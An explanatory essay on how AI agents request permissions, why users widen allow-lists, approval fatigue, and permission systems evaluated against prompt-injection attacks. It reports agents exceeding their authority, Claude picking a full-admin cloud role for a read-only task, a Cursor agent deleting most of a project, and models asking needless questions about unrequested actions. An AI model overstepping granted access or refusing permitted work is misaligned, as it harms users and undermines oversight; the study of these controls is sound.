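An agent that lacks a permission can ask for it, and if it plans ahead, it can ask only questions whose answers could change its route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out how to choose those questions, first for a robot that already has a safe but poor route (2018) and then for one that has none (2020). Their methods work well in small simulated buildings, but they rely on many assumptions about the robot and its user that don't hold for today's language-model agents.

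### Which features are worth a question?

In the building with the switch, the robot doesn't know the user's wishes about seven features: the carpet, three boxes and three doors. Zhang and colleagues think asking about all seven would be unbearably tedious for the user, so they shorten the list using *dominating policies*. A dominating policy is the best safe policy under some possible set of answers. A feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it.

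The best route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the best remaining routes all go through the second door. On the quickest, the robot pushes the first box aside; on the next, it pushes the second; and on the slowest, it goes around all the boxes. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, the second door and the first two boxes. The third box and the third door, which leads outside, are on none of these routes. The robot would leave both alone whatever answers it got, so it never needs to ask about them.

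To find these features, the algorithm first solves the linear program for the best route with nothing locked and notes which unknown features that route changes. It then locks combinations of the features found so far and solves again, until no new ones turn up. It skips combinations whose best route it already knows. For example, the best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, so locking that box as well makes no difference. In this building the algorithm solves five linear programs, while trying every subset of the seven features would take 128. In the worst case, though, the number of programs doubles with each additional relevant feature.

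The order of the questions matters too. The robot should ask about the boxes only after learning that it may open the second door behind them.

### One query before setting out

The 2018 method is for a robot that has a safe route, wants a better one and may interrupt its user only once, to ask about *k* features. Let *Q* be the set of features it asks about and *C* the set the user would actually allow it to change. After the reply, the robot may change an unknown feature only if it belongs to both sets. Write *u*(*Q*, *C*) for the value of the best policy within that limit. The *maximum regret* of a query is

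MR(*Q*) = max over *Q*′ and *C* of [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)]

A query's maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by choosing that query instead of another of the same size. The robot picks the query with the smallest maximum regret, called the *minimax-regret* query.

Suppose the robot already knows that it may open the second door, and that the route around the boxes takes 12 steps. Pushing the first box aside cuts this to 9, pushing the second cuts it to 10, and crossing the carpet takes 6. If the robot can ask about one feature, the worst cases are as follows.

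| Feature asked about | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Carpet locked, first box free | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| First box | First box locked, carpet free | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Second box | Second box locked, carpet free | 12 − 6 = 6 |

The robot asks about the carpet. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the user is to agree, which is useful in an unfamiliar building, but it may ask about something the user almost never allows.

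Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with the robot and the switch in opposite corners. They placed ten carpets at random in each of 1,500 trials. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square had a random penalty of up to 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. They scored each query from 0, for the smallest possible maximum regret, to 1, for a query that gave the robot no useful information.

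The method always matched an exhaustive search of the relevant features and needed much less computing than that search as *k* grew. It was mainly compared with a greedy heuristic, the Chain of Adversaries, which builds a query by adding whatever reduces the maximum regret most at each step. The heuristic often found the best query when *k* was small but did worse than the new method as *k* increased. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, even random questions did well. The new method's advantage was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four, which gives 210 possible queries.

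The greedy heuristic goes wrong in a variant with "revertible" doors, which the robot may open if it shuts them again. Given two questions, a robot using the heuristic asks whether the second door is locked and whether it is merely revertible, because the answers might let it leave the door open. But that would save only the one step of shutting it. The minimax-regret query, about the door and the carpet, could save far more.

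### Asking when there is no safe route yet

If the robot knows of no safe route, it needs to find one or establish that none exists. In the 2020 version, it asks about one feature at a time and starts with a probability that the user would allow each change. Zhang and colleagues look for the order of questions that leads to either result soonest on average.

Take the two-path example again. The upper path changes features 1 and 2, the lower path changes features 1 and 3, and the probabilities that these features are free are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Suppose the robot asks about feature 1 first. If it is locked, both paths are closed and the robot can stop. If it is free, the robot asks about feature 2, and only if that is locked does it ask about feature 3. The expected number of questions is

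1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

A simpler rule is to pick the path most likely to be acceptable and ask about its most promising feature. The two paths are equally likely to be acceptable, so this *most-likely-policy* rule starts with feature 2 or 3, say 2. If that is free, one more question, about feature 1, settles the matter. If it is locked, the robot asks about feature 3, and then about feature 1 if feature 3 is free. The expected number is

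1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.24

The rule wastes questions because it asks about features that don't matter if feature 1 is locked.

Finding the best order exactly takes too long in larger problems, so Zhang and colleagues treat the search as two *set-cover* problems, in which the aim is to mark at least one member of every set in a collection. To prove that a safe route exists, the robot needs a free feature in every irreducible infeasible set, here {1} and {2, 3}. To prove that none exists, it needs a locked feature on every path. Their first heuristic scores a feature by how much progress a question about it should make on both problems:

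score = (probability free) × (share of the remaining infeasible sets containing it) + (probability locked) × (share of the remaining paths containing it)

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with feature 1.

The score can favor a poor first question when one result is much more likely than the other. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, feature 1 still scores highest (0.55 against 0.5), and starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average. But features 2 and 3 are probably both locked, so asking about them first would usually take only two questions, with an average of 2.09. A second heuristic, the *inverse coverage ratio*, finds this order. For each possible question, it estimates how many more questions the robot would need after each answer, weighting the two proofs by how likely each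 is to succeed.

On a 6 × 6 grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics asked close to the fewest possible questions on average and beat the simpler rules. Each setting was tested on 200 random layouts. The second heuristic came closer to the minimum but needed slightly more computing. With 14 carpets, calculating the best question exactly took about 41 seconds each time. Simpler rules that aimed at only one of the proofs also did well when the user was very likely or very unlikely to allow most changes. The pattern was similar on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets.

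### What a proof of impossibility is worth

The robot can stop asking once the linear program has no solution even with every remaining unknown feature treated as free. In the two-path example, that happens in 58% of cases. By the figures above, the robot needs on average about 1.3 questions to learn that the errand is impossible and about 2.3 to find a safe route when one exists. An agent that can't prove a task impossible might ask about every feature before giving up, or keep working like the coding agents that used up their budgets on impossible tasks.

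The user can also act on the proof. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes *environment shaping*, in which a person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the agent does less damage. Someone who learns that both the carpet and the second door block the robot could roll up the carpet.

Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the method stops the robot whenever a side effect is unavoidable, although some users would rather have the job done. In their example, a robot pushing a box can avoid a rug only by taking ten times as long, and the user may prefer a little dirt on the rug. The robot could settle this case by asking whether the user would accept the dirt to avoid the delay. But under the 2020 method, the robot asks only whether a change is acceptable, so a user who would tolerate dirt only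 to avoid a long delay cannot say so.

### Do present agents ask?

Both methods need a complete model of the robot's surroundings, which Saisubramanian and colleagues argue is impossible outside the laboratory. If the model doesn't include the fact that pushing a box across a rug dirties the rug, the robot won't ask about it. Language-model agents have no such model to plan with, so they have to judge as they go whether a question is worthwhile.

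*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared that judgment with what agents do. It tested ten models on 48 short scenarios, such as a user asking for a tidier downloads folder. First, each model saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Then it received the same scenario as a task, with simulated tools and a way to question the user. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The second setting also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop.

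When the same models only had to judge actions, they were stricter than people about those nobody had requested. Pochampally compared twelve pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action. Without the request, the models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but in eight of the twelve cases at least two of the three human annotators would still have acted. In those eight cases, a model that followed its own judgment would have asked some needless questions.

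Written rules helped a great deal. Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy that determined when to act and when to ask, and their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. This is encouraging for allow-only lists, because "ask before doing anything that isn't listed" is such a rule. It would make agents ask at the right time, but it wouldn't determine which of several missing permissions to ask about first.

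Agents also exceed their authority less often in runs where they consult the user. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in which nothing blocked the agent from exceeding its instructions. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of 6,864 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents exceeded their authority in 21.6% of the runs without a consultation and 14.0% of those with one, even though the simulated user reliably refused improper proposals. The difference remained after adjusting for model, software and type of task, but asking may not be the cause, because agents may ask more in runs where they are already being careful.

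In ordinary use, agents usually stop for reasons other than permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, ended a turn. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments.

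Software can supply part of what the agent lacks. When Sharma and Grossman's access-control system denies an action, it shows the user exactly which permissions that action still needs. This covers only the one action, so a switch robot might get permission to push the box and then have to ask again at the door. The system can also infer permissions from an agent's plan, which would reveal both needs at once if the plan is right. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems, describes another system, MiniScope, which uses a solver to find the smallest set of privileges a task requires.

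### Can the agent rely on the answers?

In the 2018 and 2020 papers, the user always tells the truth about each feature. Real people approve more than such a user would. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. In that group, participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions the agent carried out. Some may have approved without paying attention, while others may not have minded the extra action.

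Even a modest error rate undermines the guarantee. Suppose the user in the two-path example wrongly approves changes to one in five locked features and never refuses a change to a free one. If the robot asks in the best order, it finds an apparently safe route in about 54% of cases. In 14% of all cases, that route changes something the user minds, so about a quarter of the errands the robot completes do damage, compared with none if the user's answers are truthful.

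The theory also assumes that every question can be answered yes or no. When agents in Pochampally's experiment ended a task with a question, the experimenter always replied with a plain approval and let them continue. Of the 227 questions, 120 only asked for permission, and the agent acted after 97.5% of those. The rest offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for information. The agent acted after 65.0% of the questions that offered an alternative and 33.3% of those about timing. An agent can therefore get an answer and still be stuck if it asked a question that a plain approval doesn't answer.

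User and agent must also mean the same thing by a feature. A carpet is easy to talk about, but it's often unclear from a software tool's name what it does. Yan built a classifier that translates tools into plain consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. It was tested on 100 tools it hadn't seen, deliberately including many ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Its description of what a tool does exactly matched the human labels 69.0% of the time, and it got the main action right 90.0% of the time. If the translation is wrong, a user may approve one effect and get another. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software engineering, separates whether users can answer a question from whether the answer would help.

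Finally, both papers assume that the user's answers about different features are independent. In practice they are often related, and an agent could use this to ask fewer questions. If features 2 and 3 in the example are identical boxes that the user will either allow or forbid together, the robot never needs to ask about both, and the expected number of questions falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The chance that a safe route exists also falls, from 0.42 to 0.30, because the second box no longer gives the robot a separate chance of getting through. Michael and Roesner describe a system that uses such relationships by predicting permissions from a user's past decisions.

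But they also stress that the right permission depends on the context as well as the user, so a prediction based on yesterday's answer may be wrong today. The people in Yan's study seem to have agreed. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which left most decisions for later. In the 2020 method, an answer moves a feature permanently onto the free or locked list. But when a user wants to decide each time, the agent has to ask again on the next errand.

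### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run overnight or as one step in an automated process, where nobody answers their questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, when someone starts Claude Code non-interactively without choosing a permission mode, it rejects any tool call that needs approval unless a rule already allows the call or another program approves it. A stricter setting, "dontAsk", rejects every call that would have prompted the user. It also disables the tool the agent uses to ask questions, so the session never waits for input.

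In "auto" mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. A non-interactive run without a separate program to handle approvals has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. This avoids abandoning a job over one optional step, but if the step is essential, the agent may keep working for hours on a task it can't finish.

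When a command would delete an important folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code in the terminal's auto mode asks the user and waits two minutes. If nobody responds, it denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking until the user sends another message. This compromise delays the agent by a few minutes at most and still lets a user who is at the desk decide.

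The agent could instead ask everything before the user leaves, as the 2018 robot does, but this takes more questions. In the two-path example, a robot that can ask one question at a time needs 1.7 questions on average. If it must ask them all at once, a question about feature 1 alone can't establish a safe route. By asking about features 1 and 2, it finds a safe route in 30% of cases, and it must ask about all three to find one in the full 42%. An unattended agent that asks nothing beforehand never finds one.

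## Why do people widen lists further than the task needs?

People widen allow-only lists too far because a missing permission gets in their way immediately, while an excessive one may never cause them trouble. If the switch robot is blocked at one door and the user responds by permitting every door in the building, the robot finishes its errand and nothing suggests that the new rule is too broad.

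System administrators are in the same position. When employees can't open a file they need, they complain, and an administrator changes the settings. According to *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), administrators often grant too much access this way. Many work by trial and error, partly because the software gives them too little information about what caused the denial. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security mistake. The paper on *Multiview*, a tool for diagnosing denials, notes that people may discover an excessive permission only after someone exploits it.

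The obvious way to check a fix is to repeat the action that failed, but this check succeeds even if the new rule allows far more than that action. Finding excess permissions requires trying actions that should still fail, which few people do. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, report that administrators often leave changes to access rules untested or test them by hand in an ad hoc way.

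When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it produces an error message, but nothing prompts anyone to remove a permission it doesn't need. A log of the agent's actions would show which permissions it never used, though in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

### Who pays for a broad rule?

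An invented example shows why a broad rule can look sensible to the person writing it. Suppose an agent will interrupt its user forty times during a project, at a cost of one minute each time, or 40 minutes in all. The user could instead write a broad rule that ends the interruptions but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs the user 100 hours. The expected cost of the accident is

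100 hours × 1/1,000 = 0.1 hours = 6 minutes

so the user gains 34 minutes on average by writing the rule. But an agent's accident may also harm colleagues and customers. If the total loss is 2,000 hours, most of it to other people, the expected cost is 120 minutes, or three times the cost of the interruptions.

The user benefits from the rule if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 150, but people as a whole benefit only if it is below 1 in 3,000. Between those figures, the user gains by writing a rule that makes people worse off overall.

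The user could also write a narrower rule. In this example, it takes five minutes to work out, leaves four of the forty interruptions in place and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same accident. We assume for now that the user spots every dangerous request the agent makes.

| Choice | Time spent (minutes) | Total with the user's expected loss | Total with everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
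| No new rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Narrow rule | 9 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Broad rule | 0 | 6 | 120 |

The narrow rule is by far the best choice for everyone together, but it takes the user about three minutes more than the broad one. A user who thinks only of their own time will therefore choose the broad rule, even though the narrow one would prevent most of the expected harm.

Leaving the rule in place adds to the risk. If the 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident applies to each week, and all forty interruptions would have come in the first, then by the seventh week the expected harm to the rule's author alone is greater than the benefit. The author could have kept the benefit by deleting the rule after a week. They are unlikely to learn this from experience, because about 90% of people who kept such a rule for 100 weeks would have no accident in that time.

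These results depend on how long an interruption takes, and a minute may be too high an estimate. In Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, forty approvals take just over five minutes, slightly less than the time the user can expect to lose under the broad rule. But Yan's participants had nothing else to do. A programmer also needs time to get back to what they were doing, and an agent may wait an hour for approval if its user is at lunch.

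### What users of a coding agent permit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits practically anything, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did.

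An interpreter rule is broad because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. A user may write the rule to let the agent run one test script, but the agent can then also write a program that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. The rule can therefore give the agent access that the user would have refused. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but an agent with a Python rule can read any file its user can read unless something else restricts it.

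Many users did more than write rules. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Software can make broad approval the easy choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) shows an approval request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. One option was to approve the command and stop being asked about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing it would also allow edits to files unrelated to the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that such always-allow options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

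Keeping a narrow list takes continuing work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a manager at Garner Health describes a tedious cycle of adding approved commands by hand and watching the agent's combined commands get rejected anyway. Anthropic published this account to promote an alternative, but the difficulty is real, since even a task's author often can't predict everything an agent will need.

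### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many routine requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of those.

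The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. This comparison is only suggestive, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach but has less reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

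The low overall figure may exaggerate how careless people are in their own work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so they bore none of the loss in the cost example. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall during sessions is consistent with fatigue, but part of it could arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

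People did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. They reviewed only a short series of plainly worded approval requests, more than a third of them excessive, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The excessive actions in Yan's study were also milder, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same ability.

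Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of requests isn't enough. Participants who first wrote standing rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because the standing rules determined which actions people were asked about. Still, if only the number of requests mattered, the participants who saw fewer requests should have approved a smaller share of the excessive actions.

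Developers describe similar habits. About a third of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% did this, so developers who are careful with an agent's code aren't reliably careful with its actions.

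Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully. These self-reports from volunteers don't show that knowledge makes anyone careless, but they make it doubtful that warnings alone would solve the problem.

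Some tired users turn the protection off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including flaws that hadn't yet caused harm, and automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. Because people tend to report failures, the collection can't show how often automatic approval ends badly. In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its protection against deleting files so it could delete some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had made the common mistake of allowing the agent to delete nearly everything when the task required deleting only a few duplicates.

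### Permissions written from a list of complaints

For years, system administrators have had software that widens lists for them. SELinux, a security system for Linux, labels programs and files, and denies a program access to a file unless a rule allows it for their labels. A companion tool, audit2allow, reads the log of denied operations and generates rules that would permit them, according to its manual page, *AUDIT2ALLOW(1)*. An administrator can therefore turn a long list of denials into a list of permissions in a few commands.

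But the log shows only what programs tried to do. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy* warns that a rule isn't good or secure just because the tool generated it. If a program tries to read and change `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a computer's user accounts, the tool will write a rule allowing it. O'Reilly's *Using Audit2allow* points out that SELinux may have been right to deny the operation, in which case the new rule allows something that should stay blocked.

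A generated rule may also permit much more than the denied action. Red Hat's *Analyzing SELinux denial messages* gives an example in which the program for changing passwords tries to write to `/root/test`. A rule allowing this would let the program write to any file with the same label, `admin_home_t`. The diagnostic report suggests treating the attempt as a bug. It also includes commands that keep the access blocked but stop SELinux from logging it, so a later administrator may not know about the block.

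Administrators can often make a narrower repair. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* tells them to use audit2allow only if correcting a file's label or changing one of the policy's built-in switches doesn't solve the problem. If one file has the wrong label, correcting it affects only that file, while a new rule affects every file that shares the label. These manuals don't show how often administrators choose the broader repair, but their authors evidently expected it to be tempting.

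Ready-made roles in cloud services create a similar temptation. An administrator can list the few operations a program needs, or give it a role that includes them along with hundreds of others. Agents make this mistake too. When somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked it. If the role had been granted, the user would have been able to see the bills and might never have checked what else it allowed.

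The damage from over-broad cloud permissions is harder to estimate. The Internet Society describes human error in configuration as a leading cause of security and privacy incidents, often because cloud services are so complex to set up. But configuration errors include mistakes other than excessive permissions. In its main example, the 2024 theft of AT&T customers' call and text records, the databases lacked a second login check.

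### How companies escaped their own lists

English company law shows how far this process can go. In the nineteenth century, a company had to state its *objects*, or purposes, in a public document called a memorandum. Any act outside them was *ultra vires*, or beyond the company's powers, and void. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a contract to build a railway in Belgium was void under this rule, and that even the shareholders' unanimous agreement couldn't make it valid. The list was meant to protect people who had put money into a company, but it could also invalidate ordinary business that nobody opposed.

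Lawyers responded by listing almost everything a company might ever do. Casemine's *Cotman v. Brougham* summarises a case that reached the House of Lords in 1918, in which a rubber and tobacco company's memorandum listed its objects under thirty heads. A final clause stated that no head limited any other, so a court couldn't treat rubber as the main business and the rest as supporting it. The company had underwritten shares in an oil company, and both companies later went into liquidation. The rubber company's liquidator argued that it shouldn't be liable for money still owed on the shares because buying them was outside its objects.

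The House of Lords disagreed, because the memorandum plainly allowed the company to acquire shares. Two judges, Lord Finlay and Lord Wrenbury, said critically that such drafting defeated the law's purpose of telling shareholders and outsiders what a company's business was. They suggested that Parliament might want to change the law, but they had to accept the memorandum because the official who registered the company had already certified it. The broad list made the company's contracts more secure, but it also left the company liable for a bad investment.

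Parliament eventually accepted what the lawyers had done. The Companies Act 1989 let a company state that its object was to carry on business as a general commercial company. Under section 31 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them, so an optional forbid-list has replaced the allow-only list.

The drafters had much the same incentives as someone setting up an agent. Adding another object took only a line of text, while leaving one out could make a valuable contract void. A list that permits everything protects nobody, but investors also have other protections, such as directors' legal duties and published accounts, so the process was not entirely careless. The comparison suggests that widening an agent's list until it permits everything is tolerable only if something else limits the damage.

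### When is widening a sensible correction?

Many lists, however, are too narrow to begin with. When a list omits something the task needs, adding it is the right response. A user who has watched an agent do good work for months also has some reason to trust it with more.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives this reply some support. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

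The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Such interruptions can keep a task on course, but they may come too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

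A better defence of widening is that routine approval may provide little protection. The table above was calculated for a user who catches every dangerous request. If the user catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss to everyone without a new rule is about 104 minutes, and the forty interruptions bring the total to 144, compared with 120 under the broad rule. If the user catches 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, the total is only about 88. In this example, approving by hand is better than the broad rule only for people who catch more than a third of the dangerous requests.

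The narrow rule loses most of its advantage too, because a dangerous command outside the rule still goes to the same inattentive person. If that person catches 17% of dangerous commands, the early figure for Anthropic's testers, the total is about 110 minutes. A list that refuses unlisted actions without asking anyone avoids this problem, but it may leave the agent unable to finish its task.

Many broad rules or automatic approvals don't by themselves prove carelessness. A long run of approvals doesn't show what a user wants either, since it may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Whether widening is careless depends on what the new rule permits beyond the blocked action, and whether a narrower rule would have prevented the same interruptions with little extra effort. One could check by showing a broad rule's author a log of what the agent did under it and asking which actions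 they would have approved. If a narrower rule would have covered nearly all of those, the additional permission brought risk and almost no benefit. A log without accidents wouldn't be enough to justify the broad rule, because a rare accident may not have happened yet.

Some people do widen lists carefully, as Shavit did when he checked each read-only tool before permitting it. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that for most work he lets Claude Code run without his approving each step, but he checks every call by hand when it is changing production systems. He compares the time he saves with how bad a mistake could be, which is roughly the calculation in the table.

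Whether a rule is reasonable therefore depends on where it applies. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. A rule that permits any Python program makes sense on a disposable virtual machine with no stored passwords or network access. On a laptop logged in to a company's customer database, the same rule saves its author a few clicks but puts other people's data at risk.

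## Can something better than a fixed list decide?

Several alternatives tested in 2026 let agents finish more legitimate work than a fixed list does. The simplest keep the list but change what it covers or when somebody writes it. Others have a model judge each action as it comes up. A model can permit a harmless effect that nobody thought to list, but it can also permit a harmful one that a list would have blocked.

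### Exempting reads and reviewing flagged calls

The full version of Shavit's audit is stricter than a list of tools. It blocks a call if the plan doesn't name the tool, or if the agent hasn't finished the steps the plan puts before it. If only an argument is unexpected, such as an unfamiliar recipient, it flags the call for review. Shavit also tried looser versions on the same 76 tasks.

| What the audit checks | Legitimate tasks flagged or blocked | Legitimate tasks blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
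|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 16.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Tools and arguments | 32.9% | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 40.4% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Tools and arguments, with reads of the user's own data exempt | 25.4% | 8.8% | 4.3% |

With no audit, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. Dropping the order check cut blocked tasks from 31.1% to 16.2%, and exempting reads cut them to 8.8%. The order check was a poor tradeoff because it blocked about 15% more of the tasks to stop about 2% more of the attacks. Exempting reads let no more attacks succeed, as with the plain list of tools.

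Shavit then had a reasoning model, GPT-5.2, review the flagged calls. The model received the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag. It could also run small checks, such as whether a recipient's name appeared in the request. With reads exempt, it cleared 22% of the remaining false flags in the full design and 25% in the version without the order check. In each version, it reviewed more than 200 harmful calls and cleared none of them.

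The gain for users was modest. Without the order check, the reviewer reduced flagged tasks from 27.6% to 21.1%, but blocked tasks fell only from 9.2% to 7.9%. These figures come from one set of plans, while the table averages three. Shavit hid all tool output from the reviewer so that nothing an attacker had planted there could affect its decisions, so the reviewer couldn't confirm that an unfamiliar address had come from the user's own contacts.

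The figures probably overstate both the work lost and the protection gained, because the agent in these replayed GPT-4o runs couldn't look for another route. Shavit also tried a live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but the model ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent.

### Writing part of the list later

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The recipient isn't known in advance, so a fixed list must either permit payments to anyone or forbid them all. *Sapien* can instead set a rule, before the agent starts, that requires the agent to read the transaction history first and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

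For the emailed to-do list, where even the kind of action is unknown, *Sapien* leaves a marked gap in the policy. The model that wrote the policy fills the gap once the agent has fetched the list. The new rules allowed email, but only to the list's sender.

This didn't reduce the number of failed tasks in AgentDojo. Agents under *Sapien* completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, while agents under plain lists completed at most two fewer. The benefit was tighter control on long tasks. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, *Sapien*'s policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks even if the attacker controlled the agent completely, compared with 32.4% for plain lists. In 80 runs of Toolathlon tasks, agents completed 43 with *Sapien* and 45 with no restrictions.

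However, anyone who can edit the to-do list can also extend the agent's permissions. *Sapien* argues that the user has delegated the task to the list, so its text can be treated as part of the request. This is reasonable for a private note but less so for a page that a whole department can edit. The method is also slow. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task on average, depending on the model, while an unrestricted agent took 12 to 62 seconds to complete the entire task.

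### Fixed rules about inferred properties

MetaPermit, the system built by Ma and colleagues, doesn't list actions at all. For each proposed call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions:

- Does the user want something done, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the request justify the call's arguments?

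A short, ordered set of rules turns the answers into a verdict. Suppose Alice asks for a refund to Bob and the agent proposes paying Eve. The tool serves the goal but the recipient doesn't match the request, so the system denies the call and gives the agent the reason. The system also denies the call if no rule matches.

Ma and colleagues compared the five questions with asking the same model for a direct verdict. On a matched sample of attacked tasks, agents using Qwen3-235B completed 29.3% with the five questions and 12.8% with the direct verdict. With MiniMax-M2.7 the difference was smaller, 45.7% against 42.0%. Across all the attacked tasks, MetaPermit cut successful attacks on Qwen3-235B agents from 26.5% to zero, but task completion also fell, from 62.4% with no defence to 50.1%. Most of that drop was on AgentDyn, where new needs appear partway through a task.

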